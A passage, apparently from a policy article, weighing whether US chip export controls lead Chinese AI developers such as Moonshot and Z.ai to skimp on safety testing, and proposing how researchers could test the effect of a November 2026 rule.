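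The controls could be partly responsible for this. A company with few chips may skip safety tests to save computing power, or publish its weights because it can't serve enough customers itself. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, and a company that hides where it trains its models has a reason to keep inspectors away. But American companies also publish some open-weight models, and Chinese companies might neglect safeguards even if they had all the chips they wanted. GLM-5.2's refusals suggest that some Chinese safeguards improved while the controls were in force, though the controls may not have affected that either.

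The November rule could provide a better test, because it should affect companies that rent chips abroad more than those that rely on chips inside China. Researchers could compare the two groups' safeguards, testing times and published safety reports before and after 19 November 2026. If scarcity makes developers careless, the companies that lost the most computing power should cut back the most on all three. By early December, the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai had released the flagship model it would affect.
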